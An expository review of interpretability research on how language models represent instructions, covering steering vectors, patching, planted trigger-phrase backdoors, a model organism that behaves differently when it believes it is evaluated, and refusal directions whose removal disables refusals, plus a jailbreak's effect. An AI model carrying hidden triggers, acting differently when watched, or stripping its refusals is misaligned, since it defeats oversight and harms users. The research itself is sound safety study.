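An averaged difference mixes everything that the instruction changes, so it doesn't show which part produces the rule-following behaviour. Researchers can separate the parts using features from a sparse autoencoder, such as the "encryption" feature in GPT-2 Small. Each feature corresponds to a direction, ideally with one recognisable meaning, which a researcher can add to the residual stream like any other steering vector.

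*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared single features with averaged activation differences in Gemma 2 9B. To find candidate features, Xie listed those most active at the end of prompts with the instruction and removed any that were also among the most active without it.

| What the model receives | Answers in lower case | Answers in JSON |
|---|---|---|
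| Plain request only | 0% | – |
| Written instruction | 80.0% | – |
| The word "JSON" added to the prompt | – | 67.1% |
| Averaged difference | 95.6% | 97.6% |
| Best single feature | 92.2% | 43.9% |

For lower case, both kinds of steering worked better than the written instruction. This is the clearest case here of an internal intervention reproducing an instructed behaviour, but the result comes from a single run scored only on whether the text has the required form. For JSON, the best single feature did worse than adding the word "JSON" to the prompt.

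A public catalogue describes what each feature responds to, but these descriptions were a poor guide to what the features do. Judging by their descriptions, the two features that produced lower case seemed to concern audio and punctuation. Another feature, which the catalogue links to JSON, never produced valid JSON. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains such results by distinguishing features that mainly analyse the input from features that mainly affect the output. Only the second kind should be good for steering, and the paper attributes earlier disappointing results to not telling the two apart.

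He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, found that a single feature was not enough for translation. They wrote each instruction in six ways, including in German, Chinese and Japanese, because a vector from one wording barely worked for paraphrases. They then ranked features by how often each switched on when the instruction was present. Steering Gemma 2 2B with the top feature alone never produced a French translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15 features, and declined as they added more.

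Even with 15 features, the model fully complied only 23% of the time for French translation, compared with 75% for the written instruction. He et al. also report 64% on a lenient measure that accepts partial compliance. In one answer that passed, the model responded to a Greek sentence with garbled English that included the words "French translation".

The choice of layer may explain that answer. Steering worked best in the last layer, and moving it one layer earlier cut the looser score from 64% to 33%. Features added in the last layer can only change the next token's scores directly, because no later layer processes them. One of the strongest features mainly favours the tokens "French" and "France", so a model steered this way could easily name the language instead of translating into it. Lower case is a simpler target, because a push towards lower-case tokens helps wherever the model might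 otherwise choose a capital.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) obtained better results with topics. They used AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoder features had earlier done poorly. The model must work a given topic, such as baseball, into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the request and for including the topic, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer that only repeats "baseball" scores 0, because a 0 on any one rating makes the final score 0.

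To choose features, they looked for ones that were active on posts with one user-assigned tag from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and inactive on posts with other tags. For several groups of topics, steering with these features worked about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. Filtering the features by their measured effect on the output helped only modestly. Features chosen for what they respond to were already good at producing the same topic, which makes the distinction between input and output features look less important here than in Xie's experiment. Topics may be an easier case, since a feature that detects talk of baseball could plausibly also produce it, while a feature that detects text about JSON might not make the model write in JSON.

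Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model. They consider it useful mainly in research, for testing whether a feature causes what its label describes.

### Instructions and examples use different heads

Function vectors allow a more direct comparison between written instructions and examples, because the same procedure can extract them from either. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method that Todd and colleagues had developed for examples. They replaced the examples in the prompt with an instruction, as in "Map a country to its capital city: Q: Egypt A:".

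The main difficulty was finding a prompt for comparison. Shuffling the answers in a set of examples makes them uninformative, but a single instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with three kinds of text of similar length or probability: sequences of tokens sampled from the model, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then ranked the heads as Todd and colleagues had and summed the average outputs of the top 20.

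Adding this vector to prompts without instructions or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. It worked better in chat models than in base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B did especially badly, apparently because the researchers added the vector at a layer that did not suit it.

The two procedures selected mostly different heads, sharing seven of the top 20 in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. This overlap is more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average. But if the model turned instructions and examples into the same internal task, the procedures should have selected mostly the same heads. Opiełka and colleagues had found that function vectors depend on the format of the examples, and here the selected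 heads also depended on format.

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once, which usually worked better than adding either one alone. This could mean that instructions and examples supply different information, or just that one vector was too weak. To check, they added the same vector twice, and for some models and tests this did about as well as adding both. The benefit of combining the vectors is therefore weak evidence that they carry different information, and the main evidence for two mechanisms comes from the heads.

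Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two procedures. They built one vector from the heads that mattered for instructions, using those heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and another from the heads that mattered for examples, using their average outputs on prompts with instructions. Both did worse than a normal function vector, but the first lost less accuracy in most tests. So the heads that matter for instructions also carry useful information from examples, while the heads that matter for examples are less useful for instructions. A random mismatch of heads would not explain this, because vectors from heads unrelated to either procedure left accuracy at or below its starting level.

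These results don't rule out a shared representation elsewhere in the network. The method measures only the heads' outputs at the last token, and the processing of instructions and examples could converge in a later layer. In the heads that both procedures selected, the outputs for instructions and examples became more similar in later layers.

### What the model stores before it reads the question

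The last token comes after both the instruction and the question, so its activations mix the two. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the final punctuation mark of the instruction. In a prompt such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective, the model processes that full stop before the adjective, so the activations there cannot depend on the question or contain the answer.

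Researchers ran OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the full prompt and stored the residual stream at the full stop. They then ran the same question with a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's state in one or two layers with the stored one. In many cases the right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the model must have built a usable summary of the instruction before the question appeared.

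This comes close to showing that the patch restores a rule instead of an answer, but part of the effect could have a simpler explanation. In one task, the model is instructed to print "yes" or "no" depending on whether an animal can fly. The patch might only convey that the answer should be one of those two words, which would raise both in the ranking. Comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" would distinguish the two explanations.

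### Effects larger than the sum of their parts

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that patching two layers together often helped more than the two separate effects would suggest, which they call superadditivity. They measured the effect by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the right answer's place in the ranking. It is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. An invented example shows what this does to a test of one component at a time:

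| Layers patched | Reciprocal rank | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | – |
| A only | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| B only | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Layer A appears to contribute 0.02 when tested alone, but adding it when B is already in place raises the score by 0.27, from 0.13 to 0.40. A researcher who tests each layer separately and keeps only those that raise the score by at least 0.05 would discard both, although together they have a large effect. This is a graded version of the AND arrangement, in which neither component is sufficient without the other.

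The real effects are smaller. In the base model with 1 billion parameters, patching layers 4 and 8 together gave a gain of 0.17 on the question of whether an animal can fly, while no single layer gave more than about 0.05. A plausible reason is that each patch misses different information. After a patch at layer 4, the next layers continue from the right state but can no longer read the rest of the instruction. A patch at layer 8 restores the information those layers would have gathered, but it can't supply anything the question's tokens needed to read in earlier layers.

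For antonyms, however, layer 1 alone gave a gain of 0.14 in the same model, and the best pair gave 0.16. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that superadditivity holds for every model and task they tested, but their evidence does not support this. They scored each prompt 1 if the joint effect was at least as large as the sum of the separate effects and 0 otherwise, then ran a significance test on the scores. The published statistics are consistent with a test that compared the scores with 50 instead of 0.5, so almost any data would have passed. The statistic for layers 4 and 8 implies that the joint effect matched or exceeded the sum in 57 of 100 prompts.

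Reciprocal rank can also create superadditivity by itself. Suppose the right answer starts in 11th place and each of two patches moves it up five places. Either patch alone takes it to sixth, a gain of about 0.08 in reciprocal rank, and both together take it to first, a gain of about 0.91. The patches' effects on rank are additive, but their combined gain in reciprocal rank is six times the sum of their separate gains.

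Logits avoid this distortion, and some of the published effects are subadditive when measured in logits. In one task, the model judges whether a speaker's reply means yes or no. In the 1-billion-parameter model after its first stage of instruction training, patching layer 13 raised the right answer's logit by 0.29 and patching layer 14 raised it by 0.10. Patching both raised it by 0.31, less than the sum of 0.39, as expected if the two layers hold largely the same information. The experiments justify testing components in pairs, but superadditivity is not a general property of instructions.

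### Instructions as circuit selectors

Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that the stored summary acts as a "circuit selector" that determines which later attention heads and pathways process the question, but does not carry out the task itself. "State its antonym" and "state its comparative form" would therefore send the same adjective through different parts of the network.

They tested the idea by tracing how information moved through the network, without changing anything in it. For a given input, each nonlinear step can be treated as a fixed linear one, which makes the output a sum over all the paths from the input tokens to the answer. There are too many paths to examine them all, so they followed each attention head only to the token or tokens it attended to most. They kept each path that would, on its own, place the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

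More of these paths usually started at the instruction's final punctuation mark than anywhere else. The flying question was an exception, but it still supports the idea of an early summary. Its instruction has two sentences, the second of which only asks for "yes" or "no", and most of the paths started at the end of the first. The heads active along these paths were similar across tasks in the earliest layers and diverged in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues infer that the model builds the summary with much the same components for every instruction, and that the summary then selects a different circuit for each task.

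The pattern is consistent with a selector but does not establish one, because the later heads might differ between tasks simply because the answers differ, whatever the summary does. A direct test would patch the summary of the antonym instruction into a run with the comparative instruction and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern along with the answer. The tracing also covered only the models with 1 billion parameters.

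The proposal must also fit what is known about training. Linear probes could identify the task from the stored summary with more than 98% accuracy, even in base models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore argue that base models already have the summary and that instruction training adds the ability to select a circuit. But base models can evidently use an instruction's effect if researchers supply it. Stolfo and colleagues steered the base version of Gemma 2 2B more successfully with vectors from its chat version than with its own. Davidson and colleagues found large gains in three base models when they added instruction vectors from the instruction-trained versions, though not in the Llama-3.2 models.

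The two sets of results are compatible if training mainly improves how the model passes information from the end of the instruction to the last token of the prompt, where it is about to answer. The summary sits at the end of the instruction, while the vectors that Stolfo and Davidson transferred came from the last token. A base model may represent the instruction well and be able to carry out the task, but often fail to pass the information between these positions. One could test this by patching the summary in a base model and its chat version, and measuring how much of the instruction vector then appears at the last token.

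## Rules planted behind a trigger phrase

People can word an instruction such as "answer in French" in many ways, and a prompt can hint at French without asking for it. It is therefore hard to be certain that an input does not call for the rule. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to follow a rule only after one arbitrary phrase, so that any input without the phrase is neutral. Security researchers call such a hidden rule a backdoor, because an attacker who could secretly add text to a model's training data might plant one. The planted rules described here are harmless. They change the language of a text or the label on an image, or add a typographic sign to an answer.

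### The Gaperon models

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted two rules of this kind in French–English language models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each rule has its own trigger phrase of three Latin words. The model continues an English text in French after one phrase and in German after the other.

The models learned the rules from English texts that change language mid-sentence. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about software for storing "large volumes", followed by the Latin phrase and then "de données" ("of data"). Godey and colleagues used 25,600 such texts for each phrase, and each text appeared only once in training, among trillions of other tokens. On 1,000 new documents, the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time. The smallest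 model switched to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6% of the time.

The model learned a looser condition than the phrase its developers planted. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, rearranged the three words of the French phrase in the 8-billion-parameter model. Four of the five new orders still worked about 96% of the time, and only a complete reversal lowered the rate substantially, to 69.8%. Each word consists of three tokens, and shuffling all nine tokens across the words switched the rule off. French then outscored English in 12% of prompts, compared with 98% when the phrase was intact. A researcher who used the same words in a different order as the neutral input would therefore have found almost no difference to explain.

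### From the real phrase to a fake one

Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin phrases for each real one, matching the number of tokens in each word. They placed the real or fake phrase after the opening words of 1,000 English passages and measured the log-probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. To find the heads that respond to the real phrase, they averaged each head's output over the runs with that phrase and patched the average into runs with a fake one.

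Averaging removes what is specific to individual prompts, as it does with function vectors. A head that still has a strong effect must therefore carry something the real-phrase runs share, such as a signal to continue in French. A high score does not fully confirm this, because the score would also rise if the patch favoured every French token equally.

They then looked for the heads that normally carry the output language. For this they used no Latin phrase and compared a French opening with an English one, keeping the French continuation the same. They took the ten strongest heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

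*Jaccard index = heads in both sets / heads in either set*

If two sets of ten share *x* heads, the index is *x* / (20 − *x*). Three shared heads give 3/17, or 0.18, and six give 6/14, or 0.43. These were the lowest and highest values across the three model sizes and two languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten would almost never overlap this much, since that model has 1,024 heads and the expected index is below 0.01.

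The shared heads seem to handle output language in general. Many of the same heads stood out for Italian and Spanish, for which the models have no planted phrase. However, a head's output depends on the language. In the most strongly shared head of each model, the average output after the French phrase resembled the output after ordinary French text, and the same was true for German. The cosine similarities were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Outputs for different languages were much less alike.

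Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For German, removing the shared heads raised perplexity in all three models, both after the Latin phrase and after ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways of producing French.

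If that is right, the French heads form an OR arrangement with backups elsewhere in the network. The researchers did not test this by also removing the suspected backups. Until someone does, the German result is the stronger evidence that the planted rule and ordinary language use depend on the same heads.

### From the phrase to French, step by step

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French rule through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Their score was the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. Its median was about +5.5 after the real phrase and −0.7 with no phrase. For the corrupted run, they replaced the vectors of the phrase's nine tokens with random noise, which gave a median of −0.9. They then restored one part of the network at a time:

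| Restored in the corrupted run | Recovery |
|---|---|
| All nine positions of the phrase, from the first layer on | about 100% |
| Strongest single head in the early layers | about 3% |
| Ten strongest early heads, taken together | 20–25% |
| Any one MLP in the middle layers | −5% to −20% |
| Attention in layer 17 | 22% (± 15) |
| MLP in the last layer | 62% (± 8) |

The early heads assemble the trigger phrase. Kulumba and colleagues restored the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and recovery rose in an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5. By about layer 7, that position held most of what the model needs to switch languages. No early head contributes more than about 3%, so many must be involved. They probably combine the tokens of each word before combining the words, which would explain why the order of tokens matters so much more than the order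 of words.

The signal then passes through the middle layers at the last position. Restoring any single MLP there makes recovery slightly negative. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to placing a clean activation among corrupted ones, rather than to the MLPs suppressing French. They also state that no component in the middle layers adds to the signal, which is hard to reconcile with their figure of 22% for the attention in layer 17. That figure varied widely between prompts, and their attempts to switch the behaviour on or off through this layer's attention failed.

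In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Closing 62% of the gap from −0.9 to +5.5 would bring the score to about +3, so this MLP's output alone is probably enough to put French ahead of English. But because it is the last component in the network, restoring it does not show how the model detects the phrase.

Patching the state at the last position fully restored the preference for French, and patching the final MLP restored most of it. No single component earlier in the network restored it. Both studies scored only the next token when they patched, so they did not test whether the model continues in French once it has started, though it may well do so.

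### What the language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. On ordinary French text, the probes gave French a high probability at every layer. On English prompts that ended with the real trigger phrase, they gave French a probability close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, then almost 1 at the last layer.

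Yet the signal for French was present. When Kulumba and colleagues ran the model with the intact phrase but overwrote the last position with its corrupted state, the preference for French disappeared, whichever layer they chose. The probe therefore missed a signal that controls the behaviour, whereas the probes on success and failure discussed earlier often predicted behaviour that they did not control.

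Overwriting the entire state is a crude test because it also removes all other information at that position, and Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that it can make the output nonsensical. The restoration experiment is better evidence, because putting the middle-layer state into a corrupted run restores the French output, which would not happen if the state lacked the signal.

They suggest that the signal travels in a direction perpendicular to the one that normally separates French from English, but their measurements make this hard to establish. When they subtracted the English activation from the French one for each sentence pair, the differences pointed in similar directions only in the first six layers. Layers 16 to 29 had no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to.

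The probes may also have been detecting the language of the text so far instead of the language of the next word. They were trained on complete sentences, in which the two are the same. In a prompt with the planted phrase, the text so far is English and only the next word should be French, so a probe that detects the current language would correctly output English. To check this, a researcher could train probes on English prompts that request a French continuation in ordinary words, then apply them to prompts with the planted phrase. If these probes detected the upcoming French, the model would be representing the upcoming language in its normal way, and the original probes would have been detecting the wrong property.

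### Noise or ordinary words

The figures in the table depend on noise as the corrupted input, and Zhang and Nanda had warned that noise can disrupt parts of a network it was not meant to affect. Kulumba and colleagues saw signs of this in six of ten test cases, where the model responded to noise with repeated characters, fragments of code or similar nonsense when it should have continued in English. They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger phrase's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".

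From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points, and the last MLP remained the largest contributor. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

The size of the gap in the recovery formula cannot explain why ordinary words gave a much larger percentage than noise. Ordinary words produced a score of −2.4, so the gap to the clean run was about 7.9, compared with 6.4 for noise, and a larger gap makes the percentage smaller. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference to noise disordering the other eight positions so badly that heads in layers 4 to 7 receive meaningless input and spoil the state that the researcher has just restored. Ordinary words leave those heads working. They warn in general that noise inflates recovery, but in this case it hid almost half of the effect.

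The result also suggests that the model assembles the phrase earlier than the noise experiment indicated. If the last position can restore 47% of the effect at layer 3, about half of the useful information has arrived by that layer. Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake Latin phrases as the corrupted input, found that the same model forms a representation of the phrase within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of its layers, or roughly layers 2 to 4. The results from the two more natural corrupted inputs therefore agree better with each other than either does with the result from noise.

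### Shared or separate machinery

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that planted phrases take over components the model already uses for language, whereas Kulumba and colleagues emphasise a signal that bypasses the model's normal representation of language for most of its path. The same five researchers wrote both papers, and their conclusions conflict less than they seem to because they largely concern different parts of the network.

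For French, the clearest shared heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, and the probes fail mainly in layers 17 to 26. A signal could start in heads that recognise the phrase, pass through the middle layers in a form different from that of ordinary French, and join the ordinary route to French near the end. Kulumba and colleagues take a similar view of the last layer, where the same MLP handles the planted signal and ordinary French. Denoising favours late components, so ranking heads by their patching effect would tend to place those where the routes meet near the top and those that recognise the phrase lower down.

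One remaining disagreement concerns layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no clear contribution from attention but Lasnier and colleagues found some of their strongest heads. The two studies used different corrupted inputs and scores. Lasnier and colleagues also ranked heads by their effect without reporting what share of the gap each one closed, so a head could rank in the top ten out of 1,024 and still contribute little. Layer 17 appears in both studies, and one of its heads stands out for both planted phrases in Lasnier and colleagues' data.

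"Hijack" is also a strong word for this overlap. A Jaccard index of 0.33 means five of the ten strongest heads for the French phrase are not among the ten strongest for ordinary French. Some of these five may be specific to the planted rule, while others may rank just below the top ten for ordinary French.

Comparing both phrases with the same methods would help, but this has proved difficult. Kulumba and colleagues tried to trace the German rule and got results too noisy to interpret, which they attribute to the small amount of German in the training data. The phrase still makes this model switch to German 98.3% of the time, so patching evidently may not find a clear route to a behaviour even when the behaviour is reliable. The full path from phrase to output is known for only one rule in one model.

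### One direction in image classifiers

Neither Gaperon study reports a single direction that makes the model switch to French without the trigger phrase. The result was simpler in image classifiers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose training data paired a visual pattern with one fixed label. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds an extra token whose final vector determines the label.

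Researchers averaged the difference between activations with and without the pattern, then added it to the activations of clean images at one layer. Across 33 models, the pattern produced the planted label 97.7% of the time on average. Adding the difference to all the tokens produced that label for 93.7% of clean images, and adding it to the extra token alone did so for 67.6%. Removing the direction of this difference from the models' weights cut the pattern's success rate to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction was therefore largely sufficient and largely necessary for the behaviour.

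The 67.6% is better evidence of an internal signal than the higher figure, because it comes from the extra token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. The higher figure comes from adding the average difference over all tokens in an early layer. If the pattern is always the same patch in the same place, that difference is close to a copy of the patch, and adding it is much like pasting the patch back into the image.

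The planted label is also a fixed answer, like "builder" in the Bob rule, so the direction may encode either the condition or the answer. The Gaperon rule is more demanding because the French continuation has to suit the passage.

### A cue that the model has to infer

In other models, researchers have tied a habit to a condition that the model must infer, such as whether it is being tested, rather than to a Latin phrase in the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier model by Hua and colleagues that adds type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only when it is being evaluated. In the paper's own model, the habit is to print "§" in an answer.

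Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that print "§" whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or "§" in its written reasoning. In the experiments, the system message told the model that it belonged to the X100 series.

Donnelly and colleagues compared two ways of changing how often the sign appears. One was to add a sentence to the system message saying that the conversation was or was not an evaluation. The other was to add a steering vector to the residual stream in six layers. They computed the vector from 16 pairs of short prompts by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The table gives the share of answers that contained "§":

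| Prompts | Neither | Message: evaluation | Vector: evaluation | Message: not an evaluation | Vector: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 0.5% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 62.6% | 0.9% | 37.9% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 2.8% | 51.4% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

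On real users' conversations, which do not normally call for the sign, the vector increased the sign's use about half as much as the sentence did. On IFEval, the vector produced about 30% of the sentence's increase. The difference was greatest when the model had to drop the habit. One sentence nearly eliminated the sign from multiple-choice answers, while the vector left it in 79.1% of them.

Part of the sentence's advantage may come from training. Some training conversations included a message saying the exchange was an evaluation, and Donnelly and colleagues kept only the evaluation examples in which the sign appeared. The model had therefore practised responding to that message but never to the vector. Training would not explain the effect of "not an evaluation" so easily. The exact wording matters there too, since a message saying the model was in deployment left the sign in 97.9% of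 the multiple-choice answers. Donnelly and colleagues point out that someone can evaluate a deployed model, so being in deployment does not rule out an evaluation.

They chose this vector from the five they compared because it changed the model's behaviour most without much loss of accuracy. The comparison did not include a random direction as a control.

The vector controlled the behaviour but predicted it poorly. When Donnelly and colleagues probed with the same kind of direction just before the model began its reasoning, the median AUROC over four sets of prompts was 0.485, no better than chance. Their best probe reached 0.661, but its direction was less effective for steering. On a separate sample of conversations, steering with that direction raised the share of answers with the sign from 4.4% to 12.9%, compared with 23.6% for the other vector. They did not always probe and steer at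 the same layers, so the comparison is less exact.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in models with no planted habit. They used the same 16 pairs to compute a direction in each of six open models. At its best layer, the direction separated benchmark questions from users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, but it hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the best value for random directions. Steering four of the models towards the evaluation side still made them mention tests more, raising the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

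The correlation is low partly because the models rarely mentioned tests. At least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers were rated 0, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict. Steering creates variation that ordinary prompts do not, so it can reveal an effect that would be very hard to detect by correlation.

None of this shows whether such a vector changes the model's internal signal for "this is a test" or acts directly on the habit. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studies this question in another model trained to behave differently under evaluation, by splitting the steering direction into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action. Steering with a recognition direction made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional rise in how often it mentioned them. The model that prints "§" could be checked in a similar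 way by training it to show a second, unrelated habit under the same condition. A vector that acts on recognition should switch on both habits, while one that acts directly on printing "§" should leave the second unchanged.

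## Refusing and declining to answer in chat assistants

Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests and to say so when they lack the information to answer a question. Both rules are conditional, but no fixed phrase triggers either one. A request can be harmful in almost any wording, and whether a model has the information to answer depends on what it learned in training. The neutral inputs are harmless requests for the first rule and questions about well-known facts for the second.

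### The refusal direction

Adding a single vector can make a chat model refuse harmless requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a vector in each of 13 open models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's message to mark where it ends and where the answer should begin. At each of these tokens in every layer, they computed a candidate steering vector *r*, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose between the candidates. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might directly favour a word such as "I", which begins many refusals. A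 candidate also had to make refusal more likely than not when they added it to the activations on harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues measured refusal with the log-odds of the tokens that usually begin one, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 when the probability *p* is 50%. With the chosen vectors, the average score on harmless instructions ranged from 0.13 in Llama 3 70B (a probability of about 53%) to 7.68 in Llama 3 8B (about 99.95%). The selection rule required positive scores, so the better evidence comes from 100 harmless instructions that were not used in the selection. The models normally answered such instructions, but adding the vector *r* made them refuse. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful" because poses can strain the body. They also found that removing the direction largely stopped the models from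 refusing harmful requests.

The intervention was moderate in strength, because the researchers added *r* without scaling it, which moves the average harmless activation to the harmful average. However, they added it at every token after computing it at only one, so other positions may have ended up in states that no real request would produce. They also counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, even if the model then went on to help.

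The vector reproduces the output, and it does more than insert a stock phrase, since the model made up a reason for refusing that fits yoga. But the rule is to refuse *harmful* requests, so a model that refuses to discuss yoga is breaking it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

They also compared refusals with failures to refuse in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, using a jailbreak, which is text written to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. When they appended one jailbreak string to 128 harmful instructions, the activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless instructions. A random string of the same length left it high. With the jailbreak, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from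 the request to the jailbreak string. Activation along the direction therefore tracks whether this model refuses, at least for the one string they tested.

### One direction or several

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal. These include refusals of requests that involve hate speech or crime, are incomplete, require an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular.

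Adding almost any of them had the same effect, however. Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, of which 100 called for a refusal and 100 for an answer. They chose the prompts so that the unmodified model handled exactly half of each group correctly. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of prompts refused when refusing was right, and the second is the share refused when it was wrong:

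| Source of the added direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| General safety | 100% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 94% / 97% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

A model that refuses everything is right on half of these prompts, the same as the unmodified model. A direction that strengthened the rule itself would have raised accuracy to 75%, because the model would have refused the harmful prompts it previously answered while still answering the harmless ones it had handled correctly. The best of the 33 combinations of direction and model reached 53.5%. At lower strengths, right and wrong refusals also rose together.

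The directions changed how the models refused, but none made the models better at determining when to refuse. A direction computed from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, while one computed from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Joad and colleagues repeated the experiment with sparse autoencoder features, averaging the ten most closely associated with each type of refusal. These features also increased both right and wrong refusals, whereas randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. With the features for requests to help with crime, Llama refused 59% of the prompts it should have refused and 98% of those it should have answered, so its refusals did not follow the rule.

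The different directions seem to have similar effects because they share a core of refusal features. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the structure as a cone, which is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative weights. Any direction inside the cone controls refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, so an averaged difference may be one of many directions that control refusal.

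Other studies support a single refusal direction. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that a refusal direction computed in one language works in others. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of harmful requests share a direction across tasks. Both studies concern safety refusals, which also grouped together in Joad and colleagues' comparison, so part of the disagreement is about which behaviours count as refusal. Adding vectors to harmless prompts cannot resolve the rest of the disagreement, because many different vectors make the model refuse.

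### Recognising harm and refusing

The difference that defines *r* mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful instructions are also the ones the model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused.

One study compared a model's activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, their activations were closer to those of harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore seem to represent whether a request is harmful,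 and those at the second whether the model will refuse.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot distinguish them. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm. They told the model to answer with a word of agreement, "Certainly", if it could and a word of refusal, "No", otherwise.

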